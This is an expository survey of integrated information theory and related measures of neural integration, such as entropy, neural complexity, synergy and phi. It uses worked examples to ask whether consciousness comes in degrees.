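# Consciousness as the integration of parallel information streams, and whether it comes in degrees

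## Parallel streams, integration and the senses of "graded"

A creature has phenomenal consciousness, or experience, if there is something it is like to be that creature. In *The Light & the Room*, the philosopher Andrew Lee distinguishes this from wakefulness, responsiveness and self-awareness, since a dreaming or paralysed person may lack some of these and still feel something. Experience usually seems to be a single whole, although the brain processes its contents in different places at the same time. Several theories therefore give a central role to integration, in which separate streams of information combine or depend on each other, so that the whole cannot be treated as separate parts without loss. One of these, integrated information theory, goes further and identifies consciousness with a particular kind of integration. Integration comes in degrees, which raises the question of whether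 consciousness does too.

### A bouncing ball

When a red ball bounces on a wooden floor, an onlooker sees its colour and movement, hears the thud, and has one experience of one ball. *Synchronisation of Neural Oscillations and Cross-modal Influences* describes how visual signals first reach the cortex in the primary visual area and auditory signals in the primary auditory area. Further areas within vision specialise in different attributes. The streams also differ in timing, and *Non-binding relationship between visual features* cites experiments in which people perceived colour before motion. The binding problem is the question of how the brain puts these attributes back together.

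Scholte and de Haan argued in 2025 that vision has no binding problem, because many visual neurons respond jointly to features that occur together in nature, and because deep neural networks have no separate binding operation. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replied with cases in which people bind features wrongly. In one, which Wu, Kanai and Shimojo reported in 2004, red dots in the centre of a display drift one way and green dots the other, while at the edges the pairing is reversed. People who look near the centre can see all the red dots, including those at the edges, as drifting the same way. Such an error is hard to explain unless the brain processes colour and motion separately at some point. It tells us much less about where the brain combines them, and Arnold allows that the problem may differ from the one researchers first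 envisaged. The ball example needs only the weaker assumption that the brain processes different information about the ball at the same time, even if the streams influence one another a good deal.

A second problem is why experience is unified. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* separates this question from the functional task of connecting pieces of information, such as an object's colour and its location. A factory sorting machine can link "red" to "left-hand side" and push the correct ball off the belt, but few people would infer that it has a unified experience, or any experience.

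### Convergence, mutual influence and broadcast

The simplest way to bring streams together is to feed them into one unit. *Multisensory Interplay Reveals Crossmodal Influences on 'Sensory-Specific' Brain Regions* (Driver and Noesselt, 2008) reviews the evidence for such convergence. Neurons in the deep layers of the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, receive input from vision, hearing and touch, and so do neurons in parts of the cortex such as the superior temporal sulcus. Some neurons in the colliculus respond more strongly to a sight and a sound together than the sum of their responses to each alone, though many do not. Such a neuron could register that the ball's landing and the thud happened at the same place and time. Convergence also lets the brain combine estimates. If sight and hearing give slightly different positions for the ball, the brain can weight each by its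 reliability, so that hearing counts for more at dusk than at noon.

Streams can also stay apart and alter one another. In a well-known display similar to the ball example, two identical discs slide towards each other on a screen, meet, and move apart. Observers see them either stream through each other or bounce. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Pre-coincidence brain activity predicts the perceptual outcome of streaming/bouncing motion display*, showed a silent version to volunteers and analysed the reports of 18 of them, who saw streaming on 61% of trials and bouncing on 39%. In earlier studies they cite, observers saw streaming about 80% of the time, and a brief sound as the discs met made them more likely to see bouncing, even though the discs moved in the same way. Driver and Noesselt describe a similar effect in which a single flash, paired with two beeps, looks like two flashes.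 They are more cautious about recordings in which a second sense seems to alter brain responses within about 30 milliseconds. These early effects do not appear to depend on whether the two stimuli come from the same place, so they may reflect general alerting.

The third arrangement, broadcast, sends one result to many users. It is central to global workspace theory, introduced by the psychologist Bernard Baars. Tagliazucchi, Behrens and Laufs (2013), in *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness*, summarise the idea as a conscious content becoming available to an "audience" of parallel networks, each of which can process information unconsciously. Once "red ball, coming up on the left" is in the workspace, the onlooker can remember it, remark on it and reach out to catch the ball. Broadcast differs from convergence, which brings many streams to one place, but the content it sends out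 may already have come together elsewhere.

Brains seem to mix these arrangements. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation temporarily disrupted the posterior parietal cortex, where several senses converge, and so weakened the effect of the sound on the discs. Hearing apparently influences sight partly through a convergence zone. Moutoussis and Zeki propose, more radically, that colour and motion never physically meet. On this view, which *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* restates and calls "perhaps extreme", experiences belong together only because they occur at the same time.

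### Differentiation and integration

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi (2004) compares a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Both face a screen that switches on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps when the screen lights up. Both tell light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi's first explanation is differentiation, the number of distinct states that a system can be in. The photodiode has two. The person has many more, because the screen could have shown any frame of any film, and each frame would have put the person in a different state.

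Entropy expresses this in bits. If a system can be in several states, and state *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which is how much uncertainty disappears when it lands. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits. Entropy is lower when the odds are unequal. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. The photodiode has 1 bit, like the fair coin, if light and dark are equally likely.

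The second device shows that differentiation alone cannot be the answer. The sensor chip of an idealised one-megapixel camera is in effect a million photodiodes side by side. It has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or 1,000,000 bits, and it too would enter a different state for every frame of every film. Tononi assumes that nobody would believe the camera is conscious. He argues that it lacks integration. No photodiode affects any other, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would leave each one working exactly as before. In the person's brain, the state of each element depends on the states of others, and cutting those connections is disastrous.

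Mutual information gives a first handle on this dependence. For two parts A and B it is

MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

where H(AB) is the entropy of the pair considered as one system. It measures how many bits an observer learns about one part by looking at the other. Two coins are enough to see how it behaves.

| Arrangement of two fair coins | H(A) | H(B) | H(AB) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
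| Tossed separately | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B matches A nine times in ten | 1 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Glued together, same faces up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The separate coins are like a two-pixel camera, with as many joint states as possible but no shared information. Gluing them together makes them share as much information as two coins can, but reduces their joint states from four to two. A million coins glued into one block would still have only two states, the same as a single photodiode. Tononi describes something similar in computer simulations of deep sleep, where the simulated neurons either all fire or all fall silent, whatever the stimulus. So tight coupling can destroy differentiation just as independence destroys integration, and on Tononi's account consciousness needs plenty of both.

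Mutual information can also be above zero when parts share a common cause but don't affect each other. When the camera points at the red ball, for example, neighbouring photodiodes tend to light up together because the same patch of red falls on all of them. Tononi's own measure excludes such correlations. It replaces the output of one part with random noise and counts only the differences that this makes to the other part, so the camera scores zero wherever it points.

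### Necessary, sufficient or identical

The statement that consciousness depends on integration can express at least three claims. The first is that integration is necessary for consciousness, so nothing is conscious without it. A single conscious system whose streams remained independent would refute this claim. The second is that integration is sufficient, so everything that has it is conscious. A highly integrated system with no experience would refute this one. The third is that being conscious and being integrated are the same property under two descriptions, just as being water is the same as being H₂O. This identity claim implies the other two, but they don't imply it even when combined, because two distinct properties may occur together in every case. For example, every triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and vice versa, but having equal sides is a different property from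 having equal angles.

Tononi made the identity claim in 2004, when he described experience and the capacity to integrate information as "one and the same thing". He concluded that any physical system has experience to the extent that it has this capacity, whatever its material. The photodiode and the camera lend that conclusion rather little support. Both lack rich integration and, by common intuition, consciousness, which fits the claim that integration is necessary for consciousness. But neither device shows whether the camera would become conscious if an engineer wired its million photodiodes together.

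Baars's theory also illustrates a claim that is easy to confuse with these. According to Tagliazucchi and colleagues, consciousness serves an integrative role in global workspace theory. This describes what consciousness does for the brain, and someone could accept it while denying that integration is what makes a process conscious. It also matters which kind of integration a theorist means, because evidence that broadcast is necessary is not evidence that convergence or high mutual information is necessary.

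### Four meanings of "graded"

Lee (2023) reports in *Degrees of Consciousness* that scientists often assume some creatures or mental states are more conscious than others, while a number of philosophers have called the notion of degrees of consciousness confused. Part of the trouble is that "graded" has several senses, and a property can be graded in one sense without being graded in the others.

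A property is degreed if one thing can have more of it than another. A brick has more mass than a feather, for example, but the feather still definitely has mass, and there is no state between having mass and having none. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee warns that a thing's features can come in degrees even when being that kind of thing does not. Trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, but one tree is not more of a tree than another. Similarly, the intensity or complexity of an experience can vary, but it doesn't follow that consciousness itself comes in degrees.

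A seed is not a tree and a full-grown oak is, but at some borderline stage in between there may be no fact about whether the plant is a tree. Schwitzgebel, in *Borderline consciousness*, applies the term "borderline" to consciousness that is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. This differs from ignorance, since doctors may be unable to tell whether a coma patient has any experience even if there is a definite answer. It also differs from faintness, since, as Lee points out, a creature with only slight feeling is still determinately conscious.

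Lee uses size to show that a property can have several dimensions and still come in degrees. A steamer trunk is bigger than both a tall, narrow suitcase and a short, wide one, but there may be no good answer to which suitcase is bigger overall. When a property has several dimensions, some pairs may have no overall ranking.

A continuous property need not be degreed. Hue passes from red through orange into yellow without a jump, but orange does not have more hue than red. The number of coins in a purse is degreed but not continuous, since it goes up one coin at a time. According to a summary on Andrew Y. Lee's PhilPeople page, his paper *Consciousness & Continuity* asks whether the structure of experience is really continuous or made of discrete steps. Its examples are the sight of a blue sky and the sound of a rising pitch, which both seem to vary smoothly.

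Tononi wrote that consciousness is "not an all-or-none property, but it is graded", and that it should exist to varying degrees in most systems. On this view consciousness comes in degrees, but it does not follow that it also has borderline cases, even though the phrase "all-or-none" might suggest it. Mass also comes in degrees, yet there are no borderline cases of having mass, because everything either has some or has none.

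### Creatures, global states and contents

The claim that consciousness comes in degrees can be about creatures, global states or single contents. Asking whether a dog watching a ball is more conscious than a fly watching it compares creatures. Asking whether the same person is less conscious when drowsy compares global states. *Integrated information theory* (2026) uses "global state" for the overall condition of a system or organism, and gives as examples wakeful rest, general anaesthesia and NREM sleep, which is all sleep outside the rapid-eye-movement (REM) stage. We compare single contents when we compare a ball half seen at dusk with the same ball in sunlight.

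These comparisons can give different results, since a person who is wide awake may barely make out the ball and a sleeper may dream of it vividly. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, grants that wakefulness and perceptual awareness both come in degrees, since people can be only partly awake and can only just make out a shape in the mist. But he holds that phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing, because it is definitely like something to be only partly awake. Tononi makes all three comparisons in his 2004 paper. He asks whether some animals are more conscious than others, why consciousness shrinks in dreamless sleep, and how a single percept sharpens over 100 to 200 milliseconds.

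Grading all three with one number is difficult because they involve different timescales. A percept may form in a fraction of a second, a night's sleep lasts hours, and a creature passes through many global states in a day. *Integrated information theory* notes that a single value of the theory's quantity of consciousness describes a system at one moment, and that a researcher would also need to know how the experience varies over time to characterise a global state.

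## Measuring integration from a system's activity

Mutual information compares two parts, but a brain has a great many. Multi-information extends the same subtraction to any number of units. It adds up the entropies of the units and takes away the entropy of the whole:

multi-information = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁X₂…Xₙ)

With two units, this quantity is their mutual information. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* lists "integration" and "total correlation" among the quantity's several names. It equals zero only if all the units are statistically independent.

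Three small systems show how the measure behaves. Each has three units, A, B and C, and each unit is 0 or 1 equally often. In the first system, the units are independent. In the second, B and C copy A. In the third, A and B are independent and C is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. The third is a parity system, because the number of 1s is always even.

| System | Equally likely patterns | Summed entropies | Entropy of the whole | Multi-information |
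|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | all eight | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Copies | 000, 111 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Parity | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The copies score highest, although together they can form only two patterns. Multi-information rises as units constrain one another more, so a system can reach the maximum with almost no differentiation, like the million coins glued into one block.

Any two units in the parity system behave like independent coin flips, with zero mutual information between them. The dependence appears only when an observer looks at all three, so a researcher who checked the correlation between every pair would conclude that the units were unconnected.

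### Neural complexity and the dynamic core

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*, wanted a single number that would be high only when small groups of units behave fairly independently and large groups do not. Their measure, neural complexity, starts with groups of one unit. It takes the mutual information between each unit and all the rest, and averages the results. It then does the same for groups of two, three and so on up to half the system, and adds up the averages:

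neural complexity = Σ ⟨MI(group of *k* units; all other units)⟩, for *k* = 1 to *n*/2

With three units, the only groups to consider are single units. The independent coins score 0. The copies score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and the parity system scores 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit, so the measure does not distinguish them.

Neural complexity has a wider range in larger systems. *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics* describes it as low when units are either independent or highly dependent. A hundred copies of one coin score 50 bits, because the two groups in any division share 1 bit and the measure adds up the results for 50 group sizes. But two halves of 50 units could share as much as 50 bits, and the maximum total is 1,275 bits.

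*Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* uses a modified version that does distinguish the two small systems. It tests whether multi-information grows linearly with group size. In the copies it does, with 0 bits for a single unit, 1 for a pair and 2 for the whole, so the score is zero. In the parity system, a pair has 0 bits instead of the half bit that linear growth would give, because the dependence appears only when the third unit is included. This shortfall gives a score of about 0.17 bits.

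Neural complexity is hard to compute because the number of possible groups grows rapidly with the number of units. *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* avoids this problem in brain scans by averaging over 10,000 random choices of two sets of 40 regions.

Averaging also has a more basic drawback, which is that it can give a high score to a system whose parts are independent. Suppose four coins are glued into two separate pairs. Each coin shares 1 bit with the other three, so the average for separating one coin is 1 bit. There are three ways to divide the coins two and two. One separates the pairs and gives 0 bits, while the other two break both pairs and give 2 bits each, so the average is 1.33. The two averages add up to 2.33 bits, more than the 2 bits for four copies of one coin. Yet the two pairs are independent and would naturally be described as two systems,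 not one. Tononi's later measures avoid this by using the weakest division, across which the parts depend on each other least, so the two pairs score zero.

In 1998, Tononi and Edelman proposed the dynamic core hypothesis, a theory of consciousness based on neural complexity. They began from the observation that experience is both integrated and differentiated. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, restate the hypothesis as two requirements. First, neurons contribute directly to experience only if they belong to a functional cluster, whose members depend on one another much more than on anything outside it. This cluster must become highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds. Second, the cluster must be capable of many different activity patterns, as high neural complexity would indicate.

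Unconnected neurons, like the camera chip, would fail the first requirement, and a generalised seizure fails the second because its activity is widespread but stereotyped. The hypothesis also led to predictions that researchers could not test properly for years. The thalamocortical system (the cortex and the thalamus beneath it) should support high complexity, but the cerebellum should not. Complexity should fall in NREM sleep, under general anaesthesia and in generalised seizures, but stay high in REM sleep, when people usually dream, even though the brain is largely cut off from the senses and the muscles.

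Under the dynamic core hypothesis, both requirements are necessary for consciousness. *Integrated information theory* points out that the hypothesis is meant to explain features of experience by features of neural activity, and gives no sufficient condition for consciousness. A conscious person whose brain had low complexity would therefore count against the hypothesis, but an unconscious computer with high complexity would not. Tononi went on to propose what would be sufficient in 2004.

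### Redundancy and synergy

The copies and the parity system have the same neural complexity, but their parts are related in nearly opposite ways. Suppose an observer has to work out C from A and B. In both systems, A and B together determine C completely, which is 1 bit of information. Either one alone is enough in the copies, but in the parity system neither gives any information about C without the other. Information that several parts each carry on their own is redundant, and information available only from the parts together is synergistic.

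An obvious way to detect the difference is to subtract what the parts reveal separately from what they reveal together:

whole-minus-sum = MI(AB;C) − MI(A;C) − MI(B;C)

For the parity system this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. For the copies it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, because the subtraction removes the same bit twice. Information theorists had long used this quantity with the sign reversed, calling it interaction information or co-information. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), they traditionally treated redundancy and synergy as mutually exclusive and used the sign to tell which of the two a system had.

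But a system can have both. For example, each of the three units could have two switches instead of one, with the first switches being copies of each other and the second switches following the parity rule. A and B together would then provide 2 bits of information about C, and each alone would provide 1 bit. Whole-minus-sum would be zero, as it is for three independent coins.

| System | A about C | B about C | A and B together about C | Whole-minus-sum | Redundancy | Synergy |
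|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two switches per unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, traced the negative values to this mixing of two quantities. Their remedy, partial information decomposition, splits the information that A and B carry about C into four amounts, none of which can be negative:

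MI(AB;C) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

MI(A;C) = redundancy + unique to A

MI(B;C) = redundancy + unique to B

Subtracting the second and third lines from the first leaves synergy minus redundancy. Whole-minus-sum therefore gives only the difference between them, not the amount of each.

Three equations are usually not enough to determine the four unknown amounts. The parity system is an exception. A alone reveals nothing about C, so the redundancy must be zero, and the equations then give the other three amounts. Most systems require a separate definition of one of the four. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking each state of C, finding which source provides less information about that state, and averaging these smaller amounts.

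Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy gives a strange answer in a simple case. Let A and B be independent coins, and let C be a panel with two lights, one showing A and the other showing B. A and B each seem to contribute a separate bit. But each source provides 1 bit about every state of the panel, so the definition counts 1 bit of redundancy, and the equations then also require 1 bit of synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposes a geometric one. The general idea of separating redundancy from synergy has held up better than any particular way of doing it, and *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites more than ten papers that propose their own measures.

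### Six measures on the same networks

Activity unfolds over time, so most later measures compare a system's present state with its past. The whole-minus-sum version starts with the information that the whole system's present state carries about its past, then subtracts the information that each part's present state carries about that part's own past. The result can be negative for the same reason as before. For example, if two lamps are either both on or both off, with equal probability, and then stay as they are, the pair's present state carries 1 bit of information about its past. Each lamp's present state also carries 1 bit about its own past, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

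Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared this measure with five others on the same simulated networks. They suggest that a negative score, which makes little sense as an amount of integration, makes sense as a surplus of redundancy over synergy. The units in their networks took continuous values, and each unit's new value at each step was a weighted sum of its inputs plus random noise. The researchers could vary how strongly the units influenced each other and how much the noise was shared, as if from a common source.

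| Measure | What it computes | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Information lost when the system is split | Erratic, and negative when units are strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained when the system is split | Mostly follows shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | Information available only from the parts together | Reflects both integration and segregation |
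| Decoder-based | Loss in decoding the past when links between parts are ignored | Reflects both integration and segregation |
| Geometric | Distance from the nearest system without links between the parts | Mostly follows the strength of influence |
| Causal density | Average directed flow of information between units | Reflects both integration and segregation |

The measures gave conflicting results even with two units. Mediano and colleagues held the influence between the units constant and made their noise increasingly correlated. Integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density fell to zero, and whole-minus-sum fell below zero. The geometric measure did not change, and stochastic interaction rose without limit.

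The measures agreed better on the ranking of six networks of eight units. All of them ranked the fully connected network last. A one-way ring, in which each unit influences only the next, came first on four measures and second on the other two. But an index of "small-world" structure, which rewards tight local clusters joined by short paths, ranked the ring last. The order also depended on the overall strength of the connections. When Mediano and colleagues weakened the connections, two networks that earlier researchers had designed for high whole-minus-sum scores overtook the ring on that measure.

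The paper recommends further work on integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density. On random networks, these three also tended to peak when the units were moderately correlated, as a measure of combined integration and segregation should. But all the simulations used simple linear influences, and real neurons are nonlinear. Another problem is that the value of integrated synergy depends on which definition of redundancy is chosen.

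### Synergy as a definition of integration

*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, April 2026) proposes that integrated information theory should define integration itself as synergy. Its measures keep the system's present state whole, divide its past and future into parts, and calculate how much information about the present is available only from several parts together. To do this, Griffith considers every hypothetical system in which each part alone has the same relation to the present as in the real system, and finds the one whose parts jointly carry the least information about the present. Synergy is the amount of information the real system's parts jointly carry beyond this minimum.

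The past and future can be included in the calculation in different ways, which gives four measures. The first calculates synergy separately for the past and the future and takes the smaller value, which is closest to the theory's current practice. The second treats every part of the past and every part of the future as a separate source. The third joins each part's past to its own future, so that only synergy between different parts counts. The fourth and strictest counts only information that disappears if any one of the sources is missing.

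Griffith's central example has two units that swap states at every step. The 2008, 2014 and 2023 versions of integrated information theory's measure all give this system 2 bits. Griffith's measure gives it zero because each unit's past state supplies a separate bit about the present, as with the two-light panel. He argues that the information never comes together anywhere. If two identical brain hemispheres only copied their states back and forth, he would not expect them to share a single experience.

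The case for 2 bits is that each unit's next state depends entirely on the other unit, so cutting the connections would destroy all the system's power to determine its next state. Both descriptions of the swap are correct, and they correspond to two of the ways brains combine streams. Synergy requires at least two inputs to converge on one place, while the older measures require only that the parts influence each other. Mathematics cannot settle which of these matters for consciousness, and Griffith accepts that the theory could consistently mean something other than synergy.

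His definition has odd results of its own. For example, adding memory to a system can remove all its synergy. A network in which one unit computes the exclusive-or of both units, while the other is always off, has 1 bit of synergy by the standard form of the measure. If the second unit instead keeps its previous state, the synergy drops to zero, even though the first unit still needs both inputs. This is because the first unit's previous state alone now determines whether the two units match, and the second unit's previous state alone determines its current one.

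These comparisons also used only the half of the first measure that concerns the past, because the full version was zero for every example. The calculation is well understood only for two or three sources, but the second and fourth measures need at least four.

### Dependence without influence

Systems with different wiring can produce the same activity, and they then get the same score on every measure computed from that activity. For example, an engineer can build the system of copies by wiring lamp A to control lamps B and C, or by leaving the lamps unconnected and running all three from a switch in the next room. In the parity system, C can be a gate that reads A and B, or a machine next door can pick one of the four permitted patterns at random and send each lamp its own instruction. The two versions of each system flash in exactly the same patterns, but in the second version no lamp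 affects another. Even when C is the gate, an observer can't tell that from the flashes, because each lamp is the exclusive-or of the other two.

Timing helps, but a shared outside source can still look like influence between units. Causal density measures how much one unit's present improves predictions of another's future, beyond what the rest of the system already predicts. Suppose a machine next door tosses a coin every second, and the result reaches lamp A after one second and lamp B after two. A then predicts B perfectly, and B's own history predicts nothing, so causal density would register 1 bit flowing from A to B at every step. Researchers could correct for this if they had also recorded the coin tosses, but they can't correct for a source they don't know about.

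Recordings can also miss real influence. If B lights up only when A and a fourth lamp are both on, and the fourth lamp stays off throughout the recording, the recording won't show A's connection to B. Mediano and colleagues accept this kind of limit when they describe measures of spontaneous activity as "not of mechanism, but of dynamics". Such measures describe the states that usually precede the present one, not everything that could have caused it. Most research on consciousness and complexity has still relied on them. Of the 182 studies that Sarasso and colleagues reviewed, 159 observed brains without perturbing them, though many used statistical methods to reduce the effect of common sources.

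The alternative is to intervene. Tononi's measure does this by replacing the output of one part, A, with random noise. In *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain*, Tononi (2005) calls the result effective information and notes that it covers all of A's possible effects on another part, B, including those a recording might never catch. With the three copied lamps, this means switching A on and off at random by hand. The other lamps will follow A if it controls them, but carry on as before if the switch next door does.

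## Integrated information theory: consciousness as causal integration

Tononi and his colleagues have revised integrated information theory several times since 2004, but it still measures integration by intervening on a system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2022) sets out the current version. This version consists of an argument from features of experience to requirements on a physical system, and a calculation that finds which sets of units meet those requirements.

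### Axioms and postulates

The argument begins with six claims about experience. Albantakis and colleagues call these claims axioms because they consider them undeniable and true of every conceivable experience. They pair each axiom with a postulate, a requirement that any physical system having the experience must meet.

| Axiom | Claim about every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
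|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | It has effects within itself |
| Information | It is this particular one | Its present state picks out one cause and one effect |
| Integration | It is a whole, not several separate experiences | It does so as a whole, so that any division loses something |
| Exclusion | It contains this much, no more and no less | It consists of one definite set of units at one scale |
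| Composition | It has parts that stand in relations | Groups of its units have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

The bouncing ball illustrates the last three. The onlooker has one experience of both the colour and the thud. The experience includes the ball and the floor but not the wall behind the onlooker's head. Within it, the ball is red and touches the floor.

We can test a proposed axiom by trying to conceive of an exception. Integration passes because a divided experience turns out to be two experiences, each of them whole. Space, time and the sense of self fail because people can conceive of experiences that lack them, and some report having had such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. Exclusion is the least obvious of the six axioms. The 2026 review *Integrated information theory* calls it a reasonable assumption, but not one that is obvious from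 introspection.

Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an "inference to a good explanation". It is not a deduction, and there are rival explanations. Someone could agree that experience is unified but explain its unity by timing, as Moutoussis and Zeki do, without requiring that the parts of the brain affect one another.

According to the theory, the postulates are also jointly sufficient for consciousness, because experience has no other essential properties and so a physical system has no other requirements to meet. But this follows only if every physical requirement for consciousness corresponds to an essential property of experience. Consciousness might depend on living cells, for example, even if nothing in our experience reveals it.

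Finally, the theory identifies an experience with a causal structure, made up of the causes and effects that a system's present state specifies and the ways they overlap. It does not identify the experience with the neurons themselves, since the same neurons in another state have a different structure and so a different experience.

### What a state specifies

The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance that each state of the system will lead to each other state one step later. To fill it in, a researcher would have to put the units into every possible state, including states they would never reach on their own, and record what follows. Units outside the system count as background. The researcher holds them in their present state when calculating effects, but averages over their possible past states when calculating causes, weighting each past state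 by its probability given the present.

The present state makes some next states more likely than they would be by chance. The theory scores each possible next state as follows:

effect information = p(next | now) × log₂ [p(next | now) / p(next)]

Here p(next) is the average probability of that next state over all possible present states, with equal weight for each. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. The first factor lowers the score when the outcome is uncertain. The state with the highest score is the effect that the system specifies. A matching formula picks out the cause:

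cause information = p(past | now) × log₂ [p(now | past) / p(now)]

The theory measures information in ibits, or intrinsic bits, which don't add up as ordinary bits do. If the present state completely fixes one unit's next state, the score is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 ibit. Adding a second unit whose next state is a coin toss lowers the score to ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ ibit, whereas mutual information would stay at 1 bit. A system therefore scores lower when it includes units that it doesn't control.

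### The cut that matters least

To test for integration, the theory divides the system into two or more parts and replaces some of the connections between them with random noise. For each part, the cut can affect its inputs, its outputs or both. The loss on each side is:

φₑ = p(effect | now) × log₂ [p(effect | now) / p_cut(effect | now)]

φ_c = p(cause | now) × log₂ [p(now | cause) / p_cut(now | cause)]

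where p_cut is the probability after the cut. The value for the cut is the smaller of the two, on the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". A system's integrated information, φs, is the value for the cut that matters least.

Choosing that cut requires a correction for size. In a ring of six units, each of which copies the one before it, splitting the ring into halves breaks two connections, and so does separating one unit from the other five. But counting both directions, there are 18 possible connections between the halves and only 10 between the single unit and the rest. The theory divides the loss by the number of possible connections, which makes the split into halves the weaker of the two cuts. *System Integrated Information* (2022) proves that the number of possible connections across any cut is also an upper bound on the loss from that cut. Without the correction,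 the search would tend to separate single units and miss places where two large groups barely interact. The correction is used only to find the weakest cut, and the final value is the full loss from that cut, without dividing.

### Two units that copy each other

The smallest useful example is the pair of units, A and B, that swap states at every step, for which Griffith's synergy measure is zero. Each unit is either 0 or 1. If A is 1 and B is 0 now, the previous state must have been A = 0 and B = 1, and the next state must be too. Each of the four possible states has a probability of ¼ by chance, so the present state specifies its cause and its effect with 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits each.

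There are three cuts to consider. The last column of the table shows the effect of removing the connection from B to A, which makes A's next state a coin toss while B still copies A.

| Effect side | Both connections | Connection from B to A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the specified effect | 1 | ½ |
| Effect information | 2 ibits | ½ ibit |
| Loss from cutting A to B | 1 ibit | ½ ibit |
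| Loss from cutting B to A | 1 ibit | 0 |
| Loss from cutting both | 2 ibits | ½ ibit |
| φs | 2 ibits | 0 |

The cause side gives the same numbers. With both connections, each of the three cuts loses 1 ibit per possible connection, so they tie. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by taking the cut with the largest total loss, which makes φs 2 ibits. They don't work through this pair, but the same steps reproduce their φs of 1.74 ibits for a slightly noisy ring of six units, to within rounding.

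Without the connection from B to A, the present state still specifies something, since A still controls B. But a cut from B to A now severs nothing, so the probability is the same before and after the cut. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and its logarithm is zero, so φs is zero. The remaining connection doesn't change this result, because the theory counts only the weakest cut.

The value of 2 ibits is rather sensitive to small changes. If A copies B perfectly but B copies A correctly only 99% of the time, the tie disappears and the slightly weaker connection becomes the weakest cut on its own. φs then drops by about half, to about 0.98 ibits.

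### One-way networks and silent units

The same reasoning gives φs = 0 for any network in which influence flows only one way. For example, some neurons in the superior colliculus receive signals from both the eye and the ear. If such a neuron sent nothing back to its two sources, the three would have no integrated information as a system, however thoroughly the neuron combined the sight of the ball with the thud. This is because, according to the theory, a unit belongs to a system only if it can both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. Consciousness therefore requires the streams to influence each other in both directions, not just to converge. Critics object to the theory's implication that a one-way network could behave exactly like a conscious system without being conscious.

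A silent unit, however, can count. If A and B are both 0, they stay at 0, so their activity has zero entropy and every measure of mutual information in a recording would be zero. But φs is still 2 ibits, because it depends on what would happen if A or B were 1.

This is why "information" in the theory has little to do with messages. *What Is Consciousness?* explains it as a system's power to make a difference to itself, whereas Shannon's notion concerns communication. Anyone who knows the silent pair's rule and present state can predict everything it will ever do, so it transmits nothing new. But it has information in the theory's sense because its present state rules out other causes and effects.

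Integrated information theory distinguishes between a unit that is off and one that cannot turn on. Albantakis and colleagues calculated Φ, the theory's quantity of consciousness, for a network of five units with one of them, E, in three conditions. With E on, Φ was 10.79 ibits. With E off but still able to turn on, Φ was somewhat higher. When they fixed E permanently in the off state, it dropped out of the system, and Φ fell to 3.31 ibits. The theory thus predicts that a quiet neuron and a blocked one contribute differently to experience, although neither fires. Experiments can address this distinctive prediction. It also implies that a large enough grid of idle logic gates could have a very high Φ, which many people find implausible.

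### Exclusion and grain

Many overlapping sets of units can have positive φs. Exclusion allows only the one with the highest value to be conscious, and the theory calls this set a complex. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units, A, B and C. A alone has a φs of 0.04 ibits, A and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. A and B therefore form the complex. The set of three is integrated but not conscious, and A is not conscious on its own. The search then starts again among the remaining units, so one network can contain several separate complexes. For example, three pairs of units with strong connections within each pair and weak ones between pairs would form separate complexes. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the highly modular cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness for a similar reason.

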